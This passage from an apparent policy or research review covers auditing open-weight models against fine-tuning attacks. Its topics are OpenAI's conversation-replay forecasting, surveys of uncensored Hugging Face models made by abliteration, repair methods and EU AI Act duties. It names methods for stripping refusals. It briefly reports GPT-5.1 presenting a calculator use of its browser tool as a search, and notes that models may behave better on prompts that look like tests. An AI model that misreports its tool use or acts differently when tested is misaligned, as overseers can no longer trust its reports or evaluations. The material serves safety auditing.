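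Some of the false alarms were reasonable. A harmless Kashmiri-language dataset produced a model that occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful. Egler and colleagues counted a high score for that model as an error because nobody had meant to weaken it. A provider that cares about accidental damage would want to know about such a model, so the right false-alarm rate depends on whether the provider is looking only for deliberate attempts to weaken a model or for any model that has become less safe.

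### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating how a new model will behave with ordinary users. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then counts how often the new replies contain undesired behaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

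The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance, so that it could compare them with what happened after release. For a forecast rate *p̂* and an observed rate *p*, the error is

$$
\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{\hat p}{p},\ \frac{p}{\hat p}\right)
$$

The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI's median covers all its forecasts, including those it made retrospectively for earlier models, so the figure doesn't show how well the registered forecasts did on their own. When a behaviour became much more or less common, the method predicted the direction and the new rate better than OpenAI's usual set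 of difficult prompts did.

Replay can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. It would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replayed conversations are also hard for models to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but it identified almost all items in some conventional benchmarks. Fine-tuning audits mostly use blunt dangerous requests, so a model that behaves better on prompts that look like tests could distort their results.

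However, replay says little about rare dangers. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

$$
1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^{6}}\approx 9.5\%
$$

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also come from people using the developer's product, so they don't show what someone would do after removing the model's refusals.

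A hospital could adapt the method by replaying its own past questions through its newly fine-tuned model. Its staff ask few dangerous questions, so it would still need a separate refusal test. Replaying questions through a system that searches the web is harder because the search results change. OpenAI attributes much of its error, especially the largest errors, to differences between the replay software and the real product.

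Outside auditors rarely have private conversations to replay. OpenAI tried replaying 100,000 public conversations from WildChat instead, and the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The method is still accurate enough to detect a large change in behaviour without the developer's data.

### How people actually modify models

A simulated modification is realistic if it resembles what people do to models after release, and public repositories contain some evidence of what they do. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for models whose refusals somebody had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Deleting an original does little to reduce its availability because the copies remain. Three accounts made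 52% of the copies.

The number of uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 let people uncensor a model with one command. Companies take part as well as hobbyists. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and offers several uncensored models at different prices. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

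These counts are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. Totals also depend on whether copies are included. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site a year earlier. That is more than three times the number of originals in the later survey, but close to its total of 12,360 repositories, which includes copies, merged models and datasets.

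Auditors have chosen fairly representative models. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama and Qwen are the most common families. Hossain and colleagues tested models of similar sizes from the same families.

Their methods match current practice less well. The one-command tool uses abliteration, the weight edit that Anthropic applied to GLM-5.3, and it accounted for 54% of new uncensored models in early 2026. Hossain and colleagues' attacks don't include abliteration. People also merge models and compress them by storing the weights less precisely. Casper and colleagues point out that both changes can impair safety and that researchers haven't tested them adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

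The audits aren't necessarily too mild just because they leave out some methods. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The worst versions that Hossain and colleagues found refused only about 10%. The two studies used different requests, but an audit that searches for the worst case should find a model worse than the average public one.

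For ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence from public models is more mixed than the experiments with Alpaca suggest. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight public versions of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's safety-trained release. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, but they include the original base model, which never had the safety training. The other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average, though one scored 14.2 points lower and another 6.2 points higher. In the Qwen family, the average safety score did not fall.

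*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven broke safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma did worse than its counterpart, while the 27-billion-parameter version did better. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical fine-tuning has made a model more safe or less safe.

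Neither comparison measures the effect of a typical fine-tuning job. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Makers of public models may also discard bad versions, or add safety training that an auditor's simple recipe leaves out. *SafeTune* (2026) gives advice on restoring refusals, but bases it on models that the researchers had damaged themselves. It leaves open whether the advice works on someone else's model without training records.

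Public repositories also contain no information about the models that firms fine-tune and keep private, or about the documents firms connect to those models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found a growing group of developers who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models, but download records don't show what people did with the models afterwards.

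### From a result to a decision

Developers of open-weight models learn little from finding that fine-tuning removes refusals, because it did so in every ordinary model that Hossain and colleagues tested. The release decision depends more on what the model can do once it stops refusing. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, then released it after judging that even its maliciously fine-tuned version added little to existing risks.

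In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that this comparison with existing models sets a standard that keeps changing, and that OpenAI applied it under its own rules without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable tests. The paper proposes shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and access to some weights only for verified users with approved purposes.

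A developer can also delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues discuss offering a fine-tuning service before an open release. They suggest that the developer would typically not restrict the training data, because it wants to observe the kinds of misuse that open weights would allow. A developer could instead release part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

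The UK AI Security Institute lists withholding the weights as one possible response if the tests show a serious danger. Withdrawing a model after publication can slow its spread, but existing copies remain.

Fine-tuning services have more room to adjust, because a provider can cap the number of training steps, screen the data and inspect the finished model. When Hossain and colleagues weakened their attack by limiting both the steps and the harmful data, it still did considerable damage to Qwen3-8B, but it did very little once they had tuned the Booster defence to that attack. A cap would therefore be a poor safeguard on its own, but might be a good one when combined with a suitable defence.

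A firm that downloads somebody else's fine-tuned model can ship it, reject it or repair it. Han and Takahashi tested a repair that needs no further training. They identified a pattern associated with safe behaviour in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned versions as a small, removable change to the weights. Safety scores in the Llama group rose by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss from fine-tuning. Safety also improved in the Qwen group, but ability fell more than in the Llama group, and refusals of harmless requests increased more. Han and Takahashi don't claim the repair would withstand a determined attacker.

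### What EU rules require

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest testing duties. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must carry out and document adversarial testing and assess risks that may arise from the model's use. Open-weight models in this group are not exempt. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

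A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's Appendix 3.2, which comes close to requiring simulated modification. Signatories must try to bring out a model's abilities with methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include fine-tuning, tools and prompt design. A developer of a closed model could reasonably choose methods other than fine-tuning, but tests without it seem unlikely to match what misusers of an open-weight model can do, since they can all fine-tune it.

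The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only providers of models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a firm that builds a retrieval system on someone else's model. The original developer might still need to test its model with access to search or documents if it expects people to use it that way.

People who fine-tune a model rarely take on the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06%. Someone can therefore remove a model's safeguards and republish it while staying far below the threshold.

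*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a different proposal, by Hacker and Holweg, which classifies modifications by type. Jailbreaking and similar interventions count as substantial, while retrieval and minor fine-tuning count as insubstantial. This would handle deliberate removal of safeguards better. But it would also classify as insubstantial some changes that have severely weakened refusals in experiments, such as fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples or adding five Wikipedia passages. The type of change, like the amount of computing power used, is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect on safety.

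Separate rules will apply to AI systems used in ways that the Act classes as high-risk. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the original provider foresaw it and covered it in the initial assessment. A provider that plans to update its system therefore has a reason to simulate the retraining early and document how performance changes.

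From December 2027 at the earliest, the Act will also require these providers to state the level of accuracy users can expect. For a system that its provider will retrain, the paper interprets that statement as a claim about the training recipe. One finished model would then be too little evidence, because the next model trained with the same recipe may behave differently.
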